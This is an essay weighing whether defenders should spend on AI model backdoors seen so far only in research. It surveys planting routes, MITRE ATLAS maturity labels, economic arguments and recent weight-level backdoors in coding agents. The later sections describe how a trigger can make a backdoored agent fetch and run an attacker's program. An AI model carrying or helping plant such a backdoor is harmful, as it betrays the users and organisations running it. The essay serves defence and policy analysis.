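# Should Security Teams Defend Against AI Backdoors Seen Only in Research?

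## What model backdoors are and what counts as research-only

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, image, date or topic. On all other inputs the model works normally. The behaviour that the trigger causes is called the payload, and it might be a wrong label, a false statement or insecure code. Researchers have been publishing ways to plant backdoors in neural networks since about 2017, but very few of those methods have been seen in real attacks.

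The classic example comes from *BadNets*, a paper that first circulated in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) considered a customer who lacks the computing power to train a neural network and pays someone else to do it. Playing the dishonest trainer, they took 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, which the network had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the photographs, pasted a small sticker onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits. Then they trained the network on the original photographs and the altered copies together.

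The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb or a flower, it misclassified about 94% this way. Its accuracy on clean photographs averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

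Why would the customer not notice? Gu and colleagues assume a fairly careful one, who accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private set of test pictures reaches some minimum, a*. Write P(x) = 1 when an input x contains the trigger. The attacker then needs weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) that meet two conditions:

- accuracy on the customer's test set is at least a*;
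- for every x with P(x) = 1, the output is one the attacker chose, and differs from what an honest network would give.

The customer's pictures have no stickers on them, so testing the network on those pictures can't show what a sticker does. The one notable drop in the road-sign results was in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, which fell from 88.3% to 76.3% when the bomb sticker was the trigger. The average mostly hides this drop. A customer who could compare the network with one that had no backdoor might have become suspicious, but a customer who has to outsource the training probably doesn't have a second network to compare.

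The 90% and 94% above are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The corresponding measure for defenders is the false-positive rate, the share of clean models or clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a small false-positive rate can create a lot of work. A scanner with a 1% rate, run on 100,000 clean models, will produce 1,000 false alarms for people to investigate.

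Retraining the network does not reliably remove the backdoor either. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who downloads the backdoored American network and retrains its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while one built from an American network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived, but it caused extra errors instead of one chosen mistake. Gu and colleagues strengthened it by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger. At twenty times the original strength, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

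### Where a backdoor can enter

The road-sign attacker controlled the whole training run. Most attackers would control far less, and how they could plant a backdoor depends on what they can access.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This requires no contact with the model itself. The attacker could be a contributor to a public dataset, a worker at a labelling company, or someone who buys a lapsed web address. This last method works because many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the trainer downloads whatever is at each address at the time. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), an American non-profit's public catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes a demonstration in which researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found enough expired domains on sale to carry out a poisoning attack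 on each of ten popular datasets.

To put a backdoor straight into a model's weights, an attacker needs a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered copy to the victim. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hired trainer can simply hand the altered model over. A stranger can upload it to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models, as researchers at Mithril Security did in 2023 with PoisonGPT, an open language model they had altered to give a false fact. An intruder or a disgruntled employee could instead overwrite the copy a company already uses. MITRE lists a related case in which the security firm Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software stores exposed on the internet through misconfiguration. About 70% of them let outsiders write to them, and the open ones contained more than 1,000 different AI models.

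An attacker who can rebuild the model file can also leave the weights alone and add parts. In the stop-sign case, the customer had specified the network's design, so the trainer could not add a second network to detect stickers. Researchers working on Android apps in 2021 had no such constraint. They inserted a small trigger detector into compiled models, with logic to override the original model when the detector fired. They identified 54 apps vulnerable to the attack, including some used for face authentication and financial services. An attacker would still have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone.

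Language models usually come with files besides the weights. One is the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. An attacker can edit the template to insert extra instructions when a trigger appears, without changing the weights. This requires no training data or training hardware, but the attacker must be able to republish the package, and someone must run it.

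Attackers can also target the software that builds or runs models. To do this, they must control a package that the victim installs, or a name that the victim's installer will confuse with a legitimate one. Over five days in December 2022, people installing a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, received a malicious package with the same name as one of its components. The package stole data from their machines. Someone with the same access could in principle tamper with a model during training or change its answers as it runs.

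A backdoor is hardest to plant through hardware, because the attacker has to interfere with the supply of the specialised chips that models run on. The attacker would probably be a government, or an insider at a company that designs, makes or ships the chips.

### Backdoored models and infected files

News reports about malicious AI models often describe ordinary malware carried in a model file rather than a model backdoor. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file. Attackers have uploaded such files to Hugging Face, and the ones MITRE describes gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

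Malware in a model file attacks the machine that opens it, whereas a backdoor, in the sense used here, attacks the model's output. The malware usually runs when the file is loaded, and it works even if the model never answers a question. A backdoor can leave the computer uninfected, and if it is stored in the weights (a weight-level backdoor), the file need not contain any malicious code for a scanner to find. Refusing file formats that can execute code is a good defence against malware but does not protect against altered weights.

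The word "backdoor" makes this worse, because security people have long used it for any hidden way into a computer system. In 2025, for example, the security firm Koi reported a "Postmark backdoor" in a tool that lets AI agents send email. The tool's publisher had added a line of code that copied every message to an outside address. This was a real attack on users of AI, but the attacker did not alter any model.

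### Three grades of evidence

A research-only technique is one that published work has shown but that nobody has publicly confirmed in use by a real attacker. That covers a wide range, from a result on handwritten digits to a full rehearsal against commercial software, and ATLAS has labels that separate the two ends. MITRE calls them technique maturity and added them in September 2025. The definitions come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalog's release notes:

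- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident against an AI system.

Research-only means the first two. MITRE's July 2026 release gives these labels to the routes described above:

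| Route | Name in ATLAS | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Weights | Poison AI Model | Demonstrated |
| Added parts in the network | Modify AI Model Architecture | Demonstrated |
| Chat template and similar files | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Demonstrated |
| Software that builds or runs models | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Realized |
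| Hardware | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Hardware | Feasible |
| Ordinary malware in a model file | Embed Malware | Realized |

The cases behind this label do not show that attackers already plant backdoors through training data. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, an independent copy of the ATLAS entry from May 2026, lists the expired-domain demonstration and two incidents. The first incident involved Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. A coordinated group fed it racist and offensive language until it repeated such language to other users, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In the second, from 2020, someone flooded the malware-sharing site VirusTotal with altered copies of one piece of ransomware. Several security vendors started classifying the files as that ransomware, even though most of the files would not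 run.

Both incidents were data poisoning, and neither had a trigger. Tay is close to the opposite of a backdoor, since its bad behaviour appeared unprompted and in public. "Realized" is therefore a fair label for data poisoning in general, but these incidents are no reason to move triggered backdoors out of the research-only class.

The entry for poisoned weights, *Poison AI Model*, is more straightforward. PromptRiskDB's independent copy lists three cases under it, including PoisonGPT, and all three are researchers' exercises. In July, MITRE still labeled the technique Demonstrated, and it gave the same label to the companion entry for inserting a backdoor trigger into a model's input. Chat templates got their own entry only on 31 July 2026.

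MITRE's catalog lists poisoned weights, added network parts, altered templates and embedded malware under a broader heading, Manipulate AI Model, which it labels Realized. Of the four, only embedded malware has that label itself. A reader who saw only the heading's label would think that attackers had been caught altering how models behave, when the label reflects cases of malware hidden in model files.

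The labels also indicate how much evidence there is of an attack, not how dangerous it is. A single incident is enough for an attack to be labeled Realized, even if it did little harm, and an attack that nobody has detected cannot be labeled Realized.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter that sorts the catalog by maturity label, so that defenders can set priorities between emerging and mature threats. It also announced monthly releases, so any label can go out of date quickly. A security team that sets the filter to Realized would no longer see the specific entries for poisoned weights and altered chat templates. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on the team.

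### Three kinds of defender

A company's security team mostly protects systems built on models that other people trained. It can choose which models to download and from where, check that a file matches what the developer published, and limit what a running model can do. It can rarely inspect the training data, and its budget also has to cover threats such as stolen passwords and ransomware.

A model hub can scan every file its users upload, so one check protects everyone who downloads from it, but it has no control over how uploaders trained their models. False positives are also a bigger problem for a hub than for anyone else, because each one flags a user who did nothing wrong.

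Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, control the training data and the training run. They are the only one of the three groups that can stop a backdoor from getting into a frontier model's weights. If they miss one, every product built on the model will have it too.

The dispute is whether these defenders should spend money now on backdoors that only researchers have produced. One side says budgets are limited and attackers keep succeeding with simpler methods, so defenders should deal with observed attacks first and wait for evidence on the rest. The other side says a good backdoor is designed to escape notice, so the evidence may appear only after the damage is done, and some defences have to be in place before a model is trained or downloaded.

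## The case for spending on observed attacks first

People who would deal with observed attacks first do not usually deny that backdoors work. Many of them work for companies that fight spam, phishing and malware every day, and their quarrel is over priorities. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No defender can afford to guard against everything.
2. Attackers choose the cheapest method that gets them what they want.
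3. Cheap methods still work against AI systems.
4. Money spent on a method nobody uses therefore prevents less harm than the same money spent on a method in use.

People who favor spending on observed attacks first often add that attacks in academic papers look stronger than they would be against a real company, because researchers assume the attacker has many advantages.

### Why attackers ignore most weaknesses

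The economic part of the argument predates the current worry about AI. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which should not happen if attackers always find the weakest point. They argue that someone who attacks people en masse has to make a profit on average, and that many tricks that would work on a particular person lose money when used on everyone. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

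Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, turned this into arithmetic. Suppose that only a fraction d of possible targets would yield a profit, and that the attacker needs at least a fraction T of his attacks to pay off. He picks out a share h of the profitable targets, and by mistake also picks a share m of the unprofitable ones. In a population of N people he then attacks dhN profitable targets and (1 − d)mN unprofitable ones. For the profitable ones to make up at least T of the total, he needs approximately (when d and T are small)

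h / m ≥ T / d.

If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to make money, T/d is 500, so the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Herley puts the comparable ratio for mammograms, which have decades of medical research behind them, at about 14.5.

An attacker who gets in must also turn that access into money. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can make only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model would face similar trouble. They would have to find out who is running the model, get the trigger into its input, and then turn a wrong label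 or a line of insecure code into money.

Herley accepts that defenders will sometimes misjudge which attacks matter. He concludes that because defenders can't protect against everything, they must prioritize attacks with clear evidence of success over attacks without it.

This reasoning has two gaps when applied to backdoors. Herley limits it to attackers who want money and leaves other motives as a question for research. A government or an angry employee does not need to make a profit. He also makes an exception for what he calls scalable attacks, such as phishing and computer viruses, where reaching twice as many victims costs hardly any more, and says everyone needs to defend against them. A backdoored model on a popular hub could well be scalable, at least in its distribution, because the attacker builds the backdoor once and every downloader receives it. Herley takes some comfort in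 how easy attacks on this scale are to notice, but a backdoor may not be easy to notice.

Some defenders can also take more comfort than others from an argument about averages. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that attacks requiring effort for each victim will reach only a tiny fraction of users. Attackers who use them look for targets whose value is both visible and far above average, and ignore nearly everyone else. A small firm with an ordinary customer-service model can probably assume it will be ignored, but a frontier developer or a large model hub can't.

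### What phishers do to an AI detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence that simple methods still work. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence. The team wanted to know whether criminals were using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers usually make these with gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to the input would shift the model's output.

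A security company let researchers search the logs of its commercial phishing detector, which examines screenshots of web pages for things like copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed the 9,174 it was uncertain about to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through these uncertain screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after checking about 4,600.

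The 100 pages mostly used old tricks. On 25 pages the phisher had changed the style of the company's name in the logo, on 23 the logo was blurry, and 20 used cropping. Sixteen had no company name, 13 had no logo, and 12 had a different logo. Some pages combined several of these tricks. Phishers have used similar ones for decades against software that reads text in images, and Apruzzese and colleagues saw nothing that looked like the product of gradient calculations.

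It is very hard to tell from a finished page how someone made it, and the researchers say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure. A very good adversarial example would have fooled the detector into confidently passing the page as safe, so no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore strong evidence that simple tricks are common and work to some degree, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

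The study is also about evasion, in which the attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone, and it did not look for backdoors. Its point about motive still applies to them. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real attacker would poison a dataset only as a way of getting something past the system. If a blurred logo can do that today, a phisher has little reason to spend months getting bad examples into someone's training data. The argument is less convincing where there is no easy substitute, as when an attacker wants a model to behave well for a year and then fail on a chosen date.

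A 2020 malware contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, gave much the same result with skilled people on both sides. Defenders first submitted malware detectors. Attackers then received 50 pieces of malware and had to disguise them without breaking them. The winning detector stopped 77% of the attackers' submissions, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector using a simple strategy, which was to embed the malware inside another program.

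Real systems also surround a model with other checks. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past tests for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity before models judge the content of a post. A backdoor in one of those content models would remove only the last of these four obstacles. A company that shows a language model's answers directly to customers has less of this protection.

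### What security companies choose to work on

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security firm Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not his team's first concern. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that such attacks could still help find blind spots. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, answered that a large number of more common attacks already got past detection, so "why prioritize this one?"

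Berlin's reasoning was economic. He said an attacker's main expense is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no common mark for a defender to search for, not working out the mathematics of an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale.

Biggio replied that such research makes attacks harder and shows that models are not learning what people expect them to. He readily agreed that getting past a complete commercial product is harder, and said his group had never set out to do so.

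Apruzzese and colleagues, who reprint the exchange, think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about attacks "at scale", while academic papers tend to describe a subtle attacker. This difference probably matters even more for backdoors, because an attacker who uses a trigger five times in a year does not produce the many similar cases from which a company like Sophos would learn. Since 2022, AI coding tools have also made much of the engineering that Berlin described cheaper.

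Some practitioners have been more worried than Sophos. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise surveys from 2020 to 2022, and in the earliest, which covered 28 companies, most participants said poisoning was their main worry. But many developers in these surveys admitted that they had never thought about securing their models, so low spending on a threat can mean either that people judged it unlikely or that nobody considered it.

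Sceptics can also point to a forecast that, taken literally, almost certainly failed. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The database collects AI failures of all kinds and does not count cyberattacks, so the search did not test the forecast directly. Still, if these methods had made up almost a third of all cyberattacks, they would have been hard to miss.

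Other sources state the forecast more narrowly, as 30% of all *AI* cyberattacks. These include *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (Dash, 2023), a blog post from a company that sells AI security, and VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*. That version is much harder to check, because it depends on what counts as an AI cyberattack. Under either wording, a missed forecast is a reason to distrust confident dates and percentages, but only weak evidence that the attacks will never come.

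Later Gartner surveys give some idea of what companies report. In one, according to VentureBeat, 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by an internal party and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* describes another survey, in which the attacks on AI assistants involved manipulative prompts. A company that went by these figures would spend on controlling staff access to data and limiting what a manipulated assistant can do. But neither set of figures has a separate category for backdoors, and companies can report only the incidents they know about.

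The more recent *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) takes the same view. It argues that much of the academic literature on manipulating models is removed from operational considerations and may fail in real-world situations, while ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical. This supports securing the servers, software packages and accounts around a model first. Doing so would also make some backdoors harder to plant, since an intruder who can't reach the model store can't overwrite the weights in it.

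### How realistic the laboratory attacks are

If published attacks work only under laboratory conditions, their success rates overstate the danger. There is good evidence that some of them do.

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, tested four well-known poisoning attacks on image classifiers. Two planted backdoors, and the other two aimed to make the model misclassify one particular picture with no trigger added. The researchers first recreated the conditions of the original papers as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. They averaged each result over 100 trials.

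Developers routinely flip and crop their training pictures at random so that the model learns more from them. This alone greatly weakened all four attacks, and the success rates of the two without triggers fell to 51% and 19%. One of the backdoor attacks had originally targeted a variant of AlexNet, a network that few people would still choose. Against the more common ResNet-18, its success rate was as low as 18%. Some of the poisoned pictures were visibly distorted, although they were supposed to look natural. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed only smaller changes to the pictures, every attack did significantly worse.

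This is a problem for an attacker who poisons some data and then depends on how the victim trains the model. It matters much less to an attacker who trains the model himself and hands it over, like the dishonest trainer in the road-sign experiment, because he chooses the network and the training method. An 18% success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access in their systems. The survey ran from April to July 2023. In it, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said outsiders did. Only 4.7% described a system in which outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor attack of this kind requires.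 Grosse and colleagues suggest that such limited access may help explain why so few AI security incidents have come to light.

They also compared the answers with an earlier review of 32 backdoor papers. In 20 of those papers the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other 12 less than 10%. Few companies give an outsider access to that much of their data. About 30% of the participants used no training data from public sources, and another 20% got less than a tenth of their data from them. The 10% to 30% range, which researchers had studied most, was the least common in practice.

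But an attacker may need far less than 10% of the data. In a news release from NIST, the American standards agency, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University said that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough for a poisoning attack. The attacker may not need access to the company's own copy of the data either. Of the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, only 47.1% used no public data, and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could reach companies that use public data by buying a lapsed web address on a dataset's list, without touching the companies' own systems.

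The survey result that most weakens the sceptics' case is that almost half of the participants (48.1%) said they fine-tuned a third party's model, meaning they trained it further on their own data. Only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Grosse and colleagues note that an attacker who backdoors a model that others will build on doesn't need to alter their training data. The share of companies exposed in this way is about ten times the 4.7% above, but their risk varies. The 48.1% includes companies that download a model from its original developer, which run a much smaller risk than those that take an altered copy from a stranger. Further training might also weaken a backdoor, as retraining on Swedish road signs did.

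Grosse and colleagues interpret their own survey differently from the sceptics. They say that the basic assumptions behind all six attacks they studied hold for some companies, and that companies need practical defences. They also warn that participants could describe only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. Their main criticism is that researchers study the wrong versions of the attacks.

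The harshest assessment of laboratory attacks dates from August 2026 and concerns vertical federated learning, a narrow setting in which organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model together without sharing their raw data. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that works with a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable devices. Each partner turns its records into lists of numbers and sends them to the insurer, whose part of the model combines them into a risk rating. A dishonest device maker could plant a backdoor during training and later send numbers containing a trigger, so that the insurer approves someone it should have refused.

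Every published attack that Zhao and colleagues reviewed requires the dishonest partner to know something about the task. Usually it must know at least one example that belongs to the category it wants to force. But the insurer doesn't have to tell its partners what it is predicting, or even how many categories there are. When the researchers assumed that the partner had no such knowledge, they judged that none of the existing attacks was feasible.

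They also ran nine attacks on six datasets under uniform conditions. Earlier papers had often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but three of the nine attacks scored below 30% on it in these tests. One of the three, VILLAIN, did even worse on a more realistic dataset. It cut the model's normal accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4%, which no customer would accept, and its trigger worked 0.04% of the time. Another attack, BackSplitVFL, did much better. Its success rate was at least 72% on all six datasets and reached 100% on satellite images, although it lowered the model's accuracy there by almost ten percentage points.

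The finding that no attack is practical depends heavily on what the dishonest partner knows, and assuming that the partner knows nothing may understate the risk. A device maker that signs a contract with an insurer can probably guess that the model concerns insurance risk. A talkative or bribed employee at the insurer could supply a few labelled cases, which is roughly the help that BackSplitVFL needs. Zhao and colleagues have shown that the published attacks would not work as they stand for a partner who knows nothing about the task, but this result does not cover an attacker with a source inside the company.

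Zhao and colleagues were equally critical of the defences. All those designed specifically for this setting rely on a set of records that the insurer knows to be clean, which the researchers think insurers are unlikely to have. Products modelled on this research would therefore probably not work, which is a fair reason for an insurer not to buy them this year. The same weakness means that an attacker who did find out enough about the task would meet little resistance.

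## The case for preparing before an attack is observed

If a dishonest partner did poison an insurer's model, the insurer could not develop a working defence that same week. People who want to prepare early mostly accept that simple attacks are more common today, but they think security teams should not wait for a confirmed case, for four reasons: attackers change their methods, defences take a long time to build, published research makes attacks easier, and a backdoored model may have spread widely before anyone notices the backdoor.

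Much of the recent case for preparing early comes from Microsoft. In November 2026, members of its research division and its AI Red Team published work on weight-level backdoors in AI agents, language models that can run commands and edit files. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, a method they call Lazarus. In *Kerkoporta*, a joint project with Northeastern University, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained one into models that write software. Outside Microsoft, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes one of the most detailed cases. Miyazono makes a similar argument in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* urges researchers to prioritise the threat from models that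 secretly serve one person or government.

Some of these people have an interest in the answer. Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026 on a page that also promotes its security products. Severi and Bullwinkel worked on both of the November papers, so the papers are not independent of each other. Banerjee invites researchers to work with him on the problem and says he may be able to help fund them. The sceptics at security companies also have products to sell. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to check whether the evidence supports the particular defence recommended.

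### Attackers will move to better targets

Backdoored classifiers in earlier research could do only limited harm. A network that misreads a stop sign gives one wrong answer, and the attacker still needs a car to act on it. In a coding agent, the program around the model, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes, often with the user's permissions. Zeng and colleagues point out that the payload can therefore be very short, because it only has to make the agent fetch a larger program from the attacker's server. That program can then read or change anything the agent can, including passwords and source code. This answers part of Herley's point about turning access into money, since the attacker gets the passwords directly but still has to find a way to profit from them.

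Better filters against prompt injection may also give attackers a reason to try altering a model's weights. Prompt injection is easier. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, but a defender who controls what the agent reads can try to filter them out. A weight-level backdoor needs no hidden instructions, since the name of a server or a repository can be the trigger. The incident surveys from Gartner still described manipulative prompts, however, so prompt injection still seems to work.

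Syros and colleagues found that one backdoored model can attack users of several harnesses. They trained backdoors into two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using examples from Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. The attacks succeeded 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code. With no further work, the same models reached 74% and 77% in another harness, Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. This matters because an attacker who uploads a model to a hub can't choose which harness the victim runs.

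They also say that a backdoored model can beat the original on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download it. The results only partly support this. The smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, against 31.0% for the clean version, but did slightly worse at fixing real software bugs. The larger one did worse on both tests, though it did better on one when runs that timed out were excluded. These results took two stages of training. Syros and colleagues concluded that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, though they expect backdooring them to become easier.

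Banerjee and Aarne think governments are the most likely attackers, and that their incentives will grow as AI does more important work. If North Korea learned that American agencies were using AI agents to speed up their paperwork, for example, it would have a strong reason to backdoor those agents. Banerjee and Aarne largely agree with the sceptics about ordinary criminals, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. But that judgement is about frontier models, and a criminal needs far fewer resources to upload an altered copy of a small model to a hub. They write that states sabotaging a rival's models is not an immediate concern, but that "early preparation is prudent".

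A bigger problem with the adaptation argument is that it predicts a change of method but doesn't identify the new one. Banerjee and Aarne themselves ranked poisoned training data first and direct changes to the weights lower, because such changes leave clear traces. Their examples were crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, which a developer would notice as a sudden drop in performance. Lazarus hardly affects ordinary performance, so a team that had prepared by watching for such drops would have been watching for the wrong sign. Comparing the weights with a saved clean copy would still expose it, so the ranking may hold for developers who keep such copies and check them. Limiting what an agent may do is a safer choice than defending against one predicted technique, since the limits also help against prompt injection.

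### Defences take longer to build than attacks take to copy

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small language model, in 332 seconds. The payload was a short, harmless marker. Tanveer contrasts this with the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz-utils, a common piece of Linux software. That attacker spent about two years winning people's trust. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because only 8 of 18 models produced the full payload in Tanveer's main runs, although some of the others did so under different settings.

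Defenders work on a slower timetable. Banerjee and Aarne propose government exercises in which friendly teams try to poison frontier models. One or two companies would volunteer for the pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for some government contractors. They also propose three levels of security standards. The highest, meant to protect against attackers with 1,000 people and a budget approaching $1 billion, would have to wait until the technology is ready.

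Some preparation can't be done after an attack. A developer who wants to show how a model was made has to save the data, settings and intermediate versions while training it. A customer who wants to be able to audit a model for hidden goals should agree on access to its weights and training data before signing a contract, because a supplier under suspicion has little reason to grant it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data, and a team that could only put questions to the model failed.

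Lead time does not justify every kind of early spending. Suppose a defence takes B months to put in place, and a defender gets W months of warning between the first public case and an attack on its own systems. Waiting then leaves the defender exposed for

max(0, B − W) months.

If nobody kept a training record, it effectively can't be created after an attack is observed. A scanner that already exists may take only a few days to install, so there is less reason to install it now. But a defender who is the first victim may have no warning.

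The scanners are also not very good yet. Tanveer's scanner marked all 17 clean models in its test as suspicious, and Zeng and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged about one clean model in ten. An early tool may also target the wrong technique. Microsoft presented its February scanner as a step towards assurance against "unknown or evolving manipulation", but the scanner relies partly on the tendency of poisoned models to leak the examples used to poison them. When Tanveer tried a probe of this general kind, it recovered the payload in 31 of 39 attempts from a model backdoored through its training data, and in none of 39 from a model with directly edited weights. Tanveer tested only one model of each type, but the result is not surprising, because an edited model has no poisoned examples to leak. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component among several.

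Provenance records cost less and depend less on guessing the attacker's technique. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests, which list a model's origins and later changes and let a recipient check that nobody has altered the model since the signing. They add that a signature doesn't show the model is safe. The SolarWinds attack, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, is an example from ordinary software. The attackers inserted their backdoor while the company was building an update. The company then signed the update with its own certificate, and some 18,000 customers installed it.

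The need for lead time is therefore a good reason to keep records, write audit access into contracts and fund research on detection, but not to run today's detectors on every model.

### Publication makes attacks cheaper

A published attack saves later attackers the work of inventing it. Zeng and colleagues describe their construction in detail, and the paper's first page links to a code repository. By 11 November, TechRadar had explained the idea to general readers in *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*. Those who favour early preparation conclude that defenders face more risk once a working method is public, even if no one has used it yet.

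The researchers know that their papers could help attackers, but they think secrecy would be worse. Tanveer cites Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. He calls describing the threat "strictly preferable" to leaving it undocumented. Syros and colleagues say defenders need to know the concrete steps of a realistic attack, but they kept their backdoored models off public hubs.

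Zeng and colleagues have a newer reason for doubting secrecy. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, came up with the core idea of Lazarus in February 2026. According to TechRadar, one of the researchers had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, a question other people can ask too. The team told security staff at Microsoft and elsewhere about its findings, then spent months testing the attack and building defences before publishing. The team wants such coordinated disclosure to become routine for serious weaknesses.

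The appeal to Kerckhoffs is weaker than it looks. He warned designers not to rely on secrecy, but his rule doesn't require people who find ways to attack other people's systems to publish their methods. Software researchers often withhold the details of a flaw until the maker has issued a fix. No single fix is available for AI backdoors, because anyone who can download open weights can edit them. In November, defenders received a detector that raises false alarms and a list of sensible precautions.

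Still, the detector is better because its builders understood the attack. Three of its five measurements come from the mathematics of the attack's construction. Adding them to the other two reduced false alarms from 10 to 3 among 31 clean models, and the detector still caught the same share of backdoored models. Outside researchers can make such improvements only if they know how the attack works.

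Advocates of preparation disagree about how much to disclose. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results of its exercises so that adversaries can't use them to plan attacks, and to share only anonymised lessons with companies. Syros and colleagues withheld their models, but reported which features of the training data made the backdoor work on unfamiliar projects and which omission made it fail. Without that report, an attacker would have had to learn this through failed attempts.

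So the research may speed up the adoption it warns about. The size of that effect depends on how soon attackers would have found the method themselves. Researchers had already edited backdoors into image classifiers by 2020 and into language models by 2024, so suppressing the Lazarus paper would have hidden only the latest step. Claude Code's discovery also makes independent rediscovery plausible, though a single case does not establish it. The researcher knew what to ask and could judge the answer, and many criminals lack that expertise. Delaying attackers by even a few months would have some value if defenders used the time.

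### A backdoored model may already have spread

A security company can respond to new malware by sending its customers an update, but recalling a backdoored model is harder. Instead of the original, people who run open-weight models often download a version that someone has compressed to run on cheaper hardware, trained further, or merged with another model. Each version may have a new name and still contain the backdoor, and deleting the original from a hub does not delete the copies on people's machines.

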